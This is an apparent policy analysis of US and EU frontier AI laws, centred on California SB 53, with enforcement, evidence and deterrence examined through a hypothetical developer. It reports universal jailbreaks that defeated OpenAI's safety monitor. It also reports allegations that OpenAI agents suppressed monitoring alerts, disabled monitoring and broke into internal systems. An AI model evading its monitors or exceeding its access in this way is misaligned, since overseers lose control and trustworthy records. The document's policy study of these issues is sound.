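xAI argued that rivals could learn its trade secrets from the summaries. It said that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. Trade secrets can be property, so forcing a company to disclose them without compensation may be an unconstitutional taking. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

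xAI also argued that the state was compelling it to speak. Courts are usually suspicious of such laws but allow more regulation of commercial speech. Bernal put AB 2013 in that category because buyers can use the summaries to choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

On 4 March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so whether the law is constitutional is still undecided. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

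The trade-secret argument looks weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. AB 2013 also covers models that companies released before the law existed, whereas developers know about SB 53's reporting duty before they release a model.

A free speech challenge is a more serious threat to SB 53. A company's assessment of catastrophic risk is partly opinion, unlike the source of a dataset. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material, objecting that it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject. California could answer that SB 53 concerns weapons and cyberattacks, and that it lets companies choose their own methods and thresholds.

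A developer that left out a promised safeguard might still be punished even if a challenge to the published reports succeeded, because the state would be punishing its conduct. The developer might reply, as xAI did in Colorado, that a filter changes the model's speech, but that argument is less convincing when the developer chose the filter itself.

### The states' reply

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. They wrote that they were already using state law against frontier laboratories, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

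The state attorneys general want expert federal oversight of safety testing, and incident investigations with public findings. They also want Congress to preserve their power to enforce both federal and state protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Children's privacy law offers a precedent, since Congress set a national rule and let state attorneys general sue companies that break it.

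This answers the complaint about a patchwork well, because companies could have one rule that all fifty states could still enforce. It is less persuasive to someone who distrusts elected attorneys general. Letting states keep stricter rules, as Trahan proposes, would bring back some of the differences between states that companies dislike. Somebody would have to decide whether a state law with a higher fine but a narrower duty is "more protective" than the federal one.

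The attorneys general have the stronger argument for now. Congress has not enacted a replacement, so if a state stopped enforcing its law, a developer would face fewer consequences for the same breach.

### Developer D under federal rules

Suppose D had signed the accord before releasing its unfiltered model. An outside auditor might notice the missing filter, but would report it to a committee of D's own board, and the accord doesn't oblige anyone to tell the government. California could still penalise D under SB 53.

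If D released the same model after Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a licensed examiner could judge whether D's protocols were good enough. The commerce secretary could suspend D's work only if the risk was "imminent", and D would argue that it wasn't, because nobody was known to be planning an attack. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier for much the same reason.

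If a court held that the new act displaced SB 53, California could no longer seek the civil penalty for the developer's breach of its framework. It would probably also lose the argument that the release was an unlawful business practice because it violated SB 53. California could still bring the ordinary deception claim, because the bill preserves generally applicable law. Under Trahan's version, California could also try to keep the SB 53 penalty, but it would first have to show that its law was stricter than the federal one.

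## Whether a breach can be detected and proved

Nobody can punish Developer D under any of these laws without learning that its safeguard is missing and proving it. OpenAI's critics ran into this problem in SB 53's second month in force. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, and within five days the Midas Project accused it of breaking its own safety framework. Both sides read the same public documents but disagreed mainly about one line in a table.

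### What OpenAI promised for a "High" model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Sam Altman announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that rating, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level of cyber capability. But the model had passed OpenAI's threshold on all three cyber tests and completed 80% of the attack scenarios in a simulated network, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out the High level, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

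Under this rating, OpenAI must tighten its security, set up safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations, and required heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project's complaint, however, was that OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards against misalignment in place before deployment, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

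OpenAI came close to conceding that it lacked the safeguards in question. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for the formal safeguards report that internal use would need. If the framework required these safeguards for this model, OpenAI would have found it very hard to show that it had them.

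### Two readings of one table

The disputed line calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". It sets no condition on how independently the model can work, so The Midas Project took the High rating to be enough to require the safeguards.

OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model bypasses the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". That capability means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it, so on its reading the safeguards weren't needed. OpenAI also said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make it more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that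 the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. OpenAI limited the line to large-scale internal use, and could have added a second limit for autonomy in a few words. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests a model without autonomy must still be assessed, and passes because it lacks autonomy. OpenAI's best argument is based on the rule's purpose, since the table pairs each safeguard with a risk and there is little point in guarding against a risk the model can't create.

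*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, gives the Midas Project a little more support. It was written ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about what triggers safeguards against misalignment, and it described cybersecurity as the only category that does. It did not address whether autonomy was also necessary to trigger them.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, somebody has to decide whether the model was autonomous, because on that reading a binding safeguard depended on it. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, so it relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of its own experts. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities it was still learning to evaluate.

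The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The system card contains evidence for both sides. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a demanding test of multi-stage attacks, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A judge would have to weigh this evidence without an agreed threshold for autonomy.

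The judge would also need a rule for interpreting unclear promises. California contract law generally interprets unclear wording against the party that wrote it, while courts tend to read punitive statutes narrowly when their meaning is uncertain. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute, and SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting one. If unclear wording were read in the developer's favour, every company would have a reason to write unclearly.

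News reports described the dispute as one about a release, but the disputed line is about internal use. OpenAI might have met every condition for giving the model to customers and still have broken its framework by letting staff use it widely. SB 53 covers both release and internal use, because a large developer has to comply with its whole framework.

### What the Attorney General has done since

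In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It had announced no action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint by the end of November 2026.

The California Department of Justice's visible work has been on the Hugging Face hack. It opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on 29 September and sued on 16 November. Its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says the department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. That monitoring could cover the February complaint, but the document doesn't mention it.

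California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, so a claim under SB 53 over the February release could lapse in February 2027 unless the state can point to a breach that continued. The state has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

By August, OpenAI said it was monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model was used as an agent, including in training, and that it could interrupt anything dangerous. The Midas Project had found roughly this kind of protection missing in February. A claimant could make only limited use of the change in court, because California's rules of evidence don't allow a later improvement to be used to prove earlier fault.

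### A promise the developer can rewrite

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. The new version governs the next release but does not excuse an earlier breach, which is still judged under the version in force at the time.

If OpenAI's note in the system card narrowed the framework's promise, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification, but it required nothing more if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. It is hard to tell which the note did without first settling the original dispute.

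A developer can also build flexibility into its framework from the start. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. If it met those conditions, it could sell a model with weaker protection than before and still follow its framework. The state could challenge the conclusion about risk, but it would be disputing a judgement rather than showing that OpenAI had skipped a required step.

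Much of OpenAI's framework relies on judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests before a release and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group considers all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Senior management can accept or reject its advice. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeated the automated monitor on every request in a set of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours of work. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it had other layers of protection. It may have been right, but a prosecutor who disagreed would have to argue with experts about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

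The best evidence for such an argument stays inside the company. OpenAI records its findings in separate internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and publishes a summary that it may redact. It brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. SB 53 gives the state no routine access to the internal reports. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

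### Employees who know

A safety researcher at Developer D could probably tell the Attorney General in one email what an outsider might need a year to establish. SB 53 protects risk staff from retaliation and stops developers from using contracts to silence them. Besides breaches, they can report dangers if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial threat to public safety. Staff at a company like Developer E could therefore report a danger even though the company may have broken no rule.

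The reasonable-cause test also protects employees when the wording is disputed. An OpenAI employee who read the framework as the Midas Project did could have reported a violation in February and remained protected, even if a court later preferred the company's reading.

An engineer who deploys software and happens to notice that a filter is switched off may not count as risk staff. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older and more general law, would probably protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of a statute to a public authority. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper instead.

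Whether employees know enough depends partly on the company. OpenAI lets its staff request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. A company that shares such information with only five people has fewer potential witnesses and can more easily guess who spoke. Employees with valuable company shares also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Even if a court reinstates an employee who spoke, their standing in a small industry may not recover.

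### Incident reports and subpoenas

Incident reports are of little use against a release like D's, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but their reports must meet the same definition, and they have much less information.

A subpoena is more powerful because the state chooses the questions. California's Attorney General can demand documents before suing anyone. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that investigators don't need probable cause to believe there has been a violation, as long as the law authorizes the inquiry and the demand is specific and relevant. Other states have similar powers, and Alabama used its own against OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

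But a company can answer slowly or narrowly, and the state must then go to a judge. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI in its complaint of having "thwarted" the investigation, chiefly by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that "far more is required" than OpenAI had supplied.

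When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with the office and would provide information about the hack, according to IBTimes UK. The company did hand over its count of more than 80 losses of control, but to prove 80 violations, the state would also need to know what happened each time, which model was involved and what OpenAI's staff did about it.

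California sued 48 days after the subpoena, a short time for a large company to search its records. The state may have sued partly to get better tools for obtaining evidence. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses, in serious cases by treating the disputed facts as proved. California concedes that it needs these tools, saying in a passage quoted by the Associated Press that the true extent of OpenAI's violations "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

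The suit claims only unfair competition and nuisance, not obstruction, so the state would have to prove one of those two to win anything. The European Commission is better placed because it can fine a developer for a misleading answer.

Even a cooperative company may have unreliable records. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control models during testing. A log that an agent could alter is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. This problem is much smaller for D, because its engineers would have switched off an ordinary filter and left the usual records of doing so.

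### Outside audits

Unlike a subpoena, which usually follows a suspicion, an audit could reveal a breach that nobody suspects. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and an auditor who compared D's framework with its software would ask to see the filter.

D could release a model in February, replace it in August and meet its auditor in December, when the auditor would have to reconstruct what had been running. The developer also pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed investors when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts.

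California addressed auditors in September 2026, with SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney's first draft of SB 813, in 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The original version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct. Neither original version required developers to hire an auditor. D would be unlikely to volunteer for an inspection it expected to fail, although the legal defence might attract a developer that expected to pass.

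*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which outside experts check a company's safety and security claims using secure access to information the public can't see. It describes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The lowest level would probably be enough to detect a missing filter if the audit took place while the filter was missing. But a company that switched the filter on for the auditors and off afterwards could pass anything short of continuous checks.

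The same paper proposes reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. There is a precedent in American environmental law, where the Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could already ask for less when a developer reports itself, but the developer has no assurance of this.

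Under such a rule, D's lawyers could tell its executives that reporting the missing filter this week would be cheaper than having the state find it next year. The argument works only if the state is reasonably likely to find it. If detection is rare, a company can expect to lose less money by staying silent than by paying even a heavily discounted penalty, so leniency has to be combined with audits or whistleblowing. Lawmakers would also have to deny leniency to companies that confess only after learning that an employee has already gone to the authorities.

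### The evidence against Developer D

California would probably have to prove its case against D on the balance of probabilities, the standard its courts apply to civil penalties under consumer law. It would need most of the following.

| What the state must show | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| D is a large frontier developer | Accounts showing revenue above $500 million; records of the computing used in training | D and its auditors; its cloud provider, if it rents computers |
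| D had promised the filter on the day of release | The version of the framework then in force | Public, because D had to publish it; web archives hold older copies |
| The promise applied to this model | D's test results and its rating of the model's biological capabilities | D's safety team; any outside evaluators; a summary in the transparency report |
| The filter was not running | Software settings, change records and server logs | D; possibly its cloud provider |
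| Nothing else fulfilled the promise | The internal report on safeguards; engineers' testimony | D and its current and former employees |
| D misled the public, if the state alleges this | The transparency report and sales material, set against what staff knew | The statements are public; the messages behind them are D's |
| How long the breach lasted and how many people it affected | Release dates, billing records and customer numbers | D; its payment companies and customers |

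The penalty for breaking the framework does not depend on intent, but the state would still want the emails and minutes. They could show that the decision was deliberate, which would make the violation look more severe and undermine any claim that a false statement was made in good faith.

The hardest thing to prove from outside is that the filter was not running. A tester with an ordinary account could ask the model for the kind of help the filter should block. If the model refused, the refusal might come from its training even if the filter was missing. If it answered, D could say that the filter was running but had made a mistake, as filters sometimes do. Hundreds of answers to plainly dangerous questions would be persuasive, but D's terms of use probably forbid asking such questions, and few independent researchers would want to collect the answers.

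D's own change records would settle the matter, and the engineer who made the change might too. California could subpoena both, but SB 53 does not require developers to keep software settings or server logs. D could lawfully delete them on its normal schedule until it had reason to expect an investigation.

D's last defence would be to argue, as OpenAI did in February, that its framework does not mean what critics think it means. This defence would be much weaker here, because D wrote that it would not release this particular model without the filter, and no neighbouring column qualifies that sentence.

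## Whether the penalties are large enough to change a release decision

If California proved every part of its case against Developer D, it could collect at most $3 million under SB 53 for three violations. D takes in that much about every 80 minutes. Whether the penalty affects D's decision to release the model without its filter depends on how much D gains by leaving the filter out and how likely D thinks it is that it will have to pay. The legal maximums below are real, but the figures for D's gains, customers and chances of paying are illustrative.

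### When a fine deters

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. The theory therefore covers a developer that breaks the rules only because it is in a hurry, with no wish to hurt anyone.

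*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) turns this into a formula. A company that cares only about its average profit breaks the rule if *g* is greater than *p* × *f*, where *g* is the gain from the breach, *f* is the fine and *p* is the probability of paying it. The gain can be money the company saves by skipping a precaution, such as the pollution-control equipment in the paper's example or the filter that D lacks.

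Suppose a working filter would delay D's release by two weeks, and the delay would cost D $50 million in profit. If D expects a 10% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine must exceed $500 million for installing the filter to be cheaper. If D were certain to pay, any fine over $50 million would be enough.

Polinsky and Shavell also calculate that, in the simplest case, a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company pays it, so that on average the company pays for the harm it causes. Suppose D's unfiltered model has one chance in 1,000 of contributing to an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so if D has a 10% chance of paying, the fine should be $1 billion.

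By the same arithmetic, governments could save money by investigating less and imposing larger fines, without weakening the threat to a company. But SB 53's maximum penalty is low, and California's chance of discovering a breach like D's is probably low too.

In the formula, doubling the chance of paying has the same effect as doubling the fine. But Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance matters more. If that is also true of AI companies, audits and whistleblowers, which raise the chance of paying, could deter D more than a higher maximum fine would.

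### What Developer D could expect to pay

The table compares the maximum penalties with D's annual revenue of $20 billion. The last column shows each maximum multiplied by a 10% chance of paying it.

| Penalty | Maximum for D | Share of annual revenue | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, three violations | $3 million | 0.015% | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, three violations, with the second and third counted as repeats | $7 million | 0.035% | $700,000 |
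| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 3% | $60 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, 240,000 violations at $2,500 | $600 million | 3% | $60 million |

SB 53's penalty would not deter D even if D were certain to pay it, because D would still keep $47 million of its gain after paying $3 million. The same is true of the RAISE Act's penalty.

The European fine is only just large enough to deter D, since its expected cost of $60 million exceeds the $50 million that D gains from the release. If D put its chance of paying at 8%, the expected cost would fall to $48 million and the release would be profitable. It would also be profitable if D expected the Commission to impose half the maximum.

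D could face several of these penalties at once, because the same leaked email could lead to cases in both California and the EU. If D received the maximum penalty in every row, it would owe $1.21 billion, for an expected cost of $121 million. Nearly all of the total comes from the EU AI Act and the Unfair Competition Law.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Once a breach becomes public, D faces other costs. Its legal fees for a long case could easily exceed $3 million. If customers who provide 1% of its revenue left, D would lose $200 million a year.

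These losses can occur without any fine. OpenAI had paid California nothing when its spokesperson said, according to IBTimes UK, that it had tightened its safeguards and notified affected organisations. This is some evidence that publicity and an investigation can change a company's behaviour, although it relies on OpenAI's own account. The company also had reasons of its own to act, since California alleges that OpenAI's agents had broken into OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones.

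Reputation is a less reliable deterrent for D than for a company that endangers its own customers, because the missing biological-weapons filter mainly endangers people who are not D's customers. Some customers may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. If every large developer has had a similar scandal, the other customers have no better developer to switch to.

The formula also treats a company as having a single set of interests. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may gain from a release that costs the shareholders money, because the company pays the SB 53 penalty and the executive does not. Personal liability, which Florida is seeking against Altman, would expose the executive to a loss too.

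Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who dislike risk are easier to deter. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't need to worry much about a 10% chance that one of them pays $600 million. D's founders probably do, because most of their wealth is in D.

### What counts as one violation

SB 53 doesn't define "violation", so what counts as one violation could matter far more to D than the $1 million figure. Suppose D has sold the model for 90 days and has 100,000 customers in California.

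| Unit | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Each model released | 1 | $1 million |
| Each document or duty | 3 | $3 million |
| Each day on sale | 90 | $90 million |
| Each affected customer | 100,000 | $100 billion |

The last figure is five times D's annual revenue, and a judge would be very unlikely to accept it. A legislature that allows up to $1 million per violation presumably expects only a handful of violations.

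Counting each day as a separate violation is more plausible. The state could argue that D fails to comply with its framework again every day it sells the model without the filter. But legislators who want a daily penalty usually write one into the law, as New York's did for missing disclosure statements, and D would argue that California's legislature chose not to. The most natural reading is probably to count each document or duty, because the penalty clause lists failures of that kind.

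California courts have much more experience of counting violations under consumer law. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a false-advertising case about encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false statements, however many that person heard. Courts have since chosen what to count based on the facts of each case.

The pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson shows how many violations a court can count. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and another 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, a separate statute that also allows up to $2,500 per violation. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to nearly $344 million before the appeal.

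The judge reached these numbers partly by counting each printed piece of marketing material he estimated had gone to California, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties*. The appeals court found only one error, which was that the judge had also penalised sales conversations although the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said in them. The correction saved the company about $42 million, according to the HCAMag headline *Johnson & Johnson, Ethicon catch a $42 million break from California court*. At $1,250 each, that is roughly 33,600 violations.

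The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses, asked the US Supreme Court to take the case and set "rational boundaries" on such penalties. The Court declined in 2023.

A high count of violations doesn't always produce a high penalty. The judge who fined Ashford University for misleading prospective students counted its sales calls but charged only $9 for each, according to Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC*. The total was still $22 million, which implies about 2.4 million penalties. An appeals court held in 2024 that the judge had wrongly included some of the calls.

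For D, 240,000 violations would cost about $2.2 million at the Ashford rate, $300 million at the Johnson & Johnson rate and $600 million at the maximum. California could reach that number with 120,000 customers if it proved one violation of each of the two consumer laws for every customer. It would also have to persuade the judge that customers who never opened D's safety framework should count toward the total. That would be harder to argue than in the Johnson & Johnson case, where the brochures were sales material.

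Under the Unfair Competition Law, judges are to consider the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant owns. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits penalties. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), the California Supreme Court said courts applying the ban should weigh the defendant's culpability, the harm, the penalties in similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. D could hardly claim to be unable to pay, and it left the filter out on purpose, so its best argument would be that nobody has been hurt.

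### How legislators lowered the maximum

SB 53 originally set a maximum penalty of $10 million, with several tiers that rose with the seriousness of the violation. The legislature cut the maximum to $1 million and removed the tiers to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's staff called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

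New York made a similar cut. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The amended law allows up to $1 million and $3 million.

For a company as large as D, California's reduction made little difference. Three violations at the old maximum would have cost $30 million, still less than the $50 million D gains. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, though, the reduction from $30 million to $3 million lowered the maximum penalty for three violations from 6% of a year's revenue to 0.6%.

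SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations, so the cap would have risen as training became more expensive. If D had spent $1 billion on that computing, it could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

But even a $100 million penalty would not have deterred D if it had a 10% chance of paying, because the expected cost would have been only $10 million. D might also have escaped the penalty altogether. According to the committee's analysis, these penalties would apply when a model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. D would have said that its model met none of these conditions.

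Training cost is also a poor measure of what a developer gains or what others might lose. If a company had found a way to train an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the cost, its maximum penalty would have fallen by 90%.

### Fines compared with orders to stop selling

If D earns $25 million a day from the unfiltered model, a little under half of its total revenue, the $3 million maximum under SB 53 equals about three hours of sales from the model, and the $600 million maximum in the EU equals 24 days. A worldwide order that took the model off the market for 30 days would cost D $750 million in revenue. With a 10% chance of such an order, the expected cost is $75 million.

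D's lost profit would be smaller, because D would save the cost of running the model and could move some customers to an older one. But some customers would go to a competitor and stay there. No single enforcer could impose the whole loss, since a European withdrawal covers only the EU market and an American judge might limit an order to one state.

D can compare a fine with the profit from the release, pay it and carry on. If D ignores a court order, however, it faces further penalties until it obeys. The state also doesn't need to estimate D's gain to make an order effective, whereas a fine that is slightly too low may achieve nothing.

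Orders also give D a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. If the judge lets sales resume once the filter is running and the work takes two weeks, D loses $350 million in revenue. D can shorten the interruption by assigning more engineers.

A court order to stop sales usually comes late. If it comes six months after the release, D has already taken in about $4.5 billion from the model. Disgorgement could recover the profit, but it deters poorly on its own because a company with a 10% chance of having to give back a $50 million gain loses only $5 million on average. This is a good reason for a state to ask for several remedies together.

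SB 53 does not authorize an injunction, so California would need to use one of its older laws to seek one. New York's position is less clear. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists an injunction among the remedies in the amending bill, but the enacted penalty section appears to provide only for monetary penalties.

Judges have good reason to be more careful about ordering a company to take a model off the market than about imposing a fine. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a fine costs society nothing, because it only moves money from the company to the state. Withdrawing a widely used model also hurts the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, and they cannot recover the lost weeks if the judge turns out to be wrong about the danger.

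### The case against heavier penalties

Heavier penalties would give developers more reason to promise less in their frameworks and disclose less about their tests and incidents. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that high sanctions can make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If California raised D's maximum fine tenfold, from $3 million to $30 million, but the chance of paying fell from 10% to 4%, the expected cost, and so the deterrent, would rise only fourfold, from $300,000 to $1.2 million.

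The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation without paying. The first complaint is weak because $1 million is only the maximum. The correction period would help a company that had filed a form late, but it would also let D sell its unfiltered model until the state noticed, install the filter within 60 days and pay nothing.

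Heavy penalties can also favour the largest companies. A fixed fine weighs more on a smaller developer, and so does the cost of the lawyers and compliance staff needed to avoid it. Basing the fine on a percentage of revenue solves the first problem but not the second. The EU solves the first only partly, because it caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and €15 million is more than 3% for any company with turnover below €500 million. Weak penalties can harm competition too. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without it, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

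Under the economic theory, fines can also be too high. Suppose D's model has only one chance in 10,000 of contributing to the $100 billion attack. The expected harm is then $10 million, less than the $50 million that D gains by releasing early. On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, D should release early and pay for the harm through an expected fine of $10 million. A 10% chance of a $600 million fine would make D wait, and the public would get a useful model two weeks later than it should.

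That conclusion depends on the estimate of the risk and on counting D's profit as a benefit to be weighed against other people's deaths. Many people would dispute both. Nobody can reliably tell one chance in 1,000 from one in 10,000 for an event that has never happened. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers object to counting the offender's gain from harmful acts, and that leaving it out would justify higher sanctions and more enforcement.
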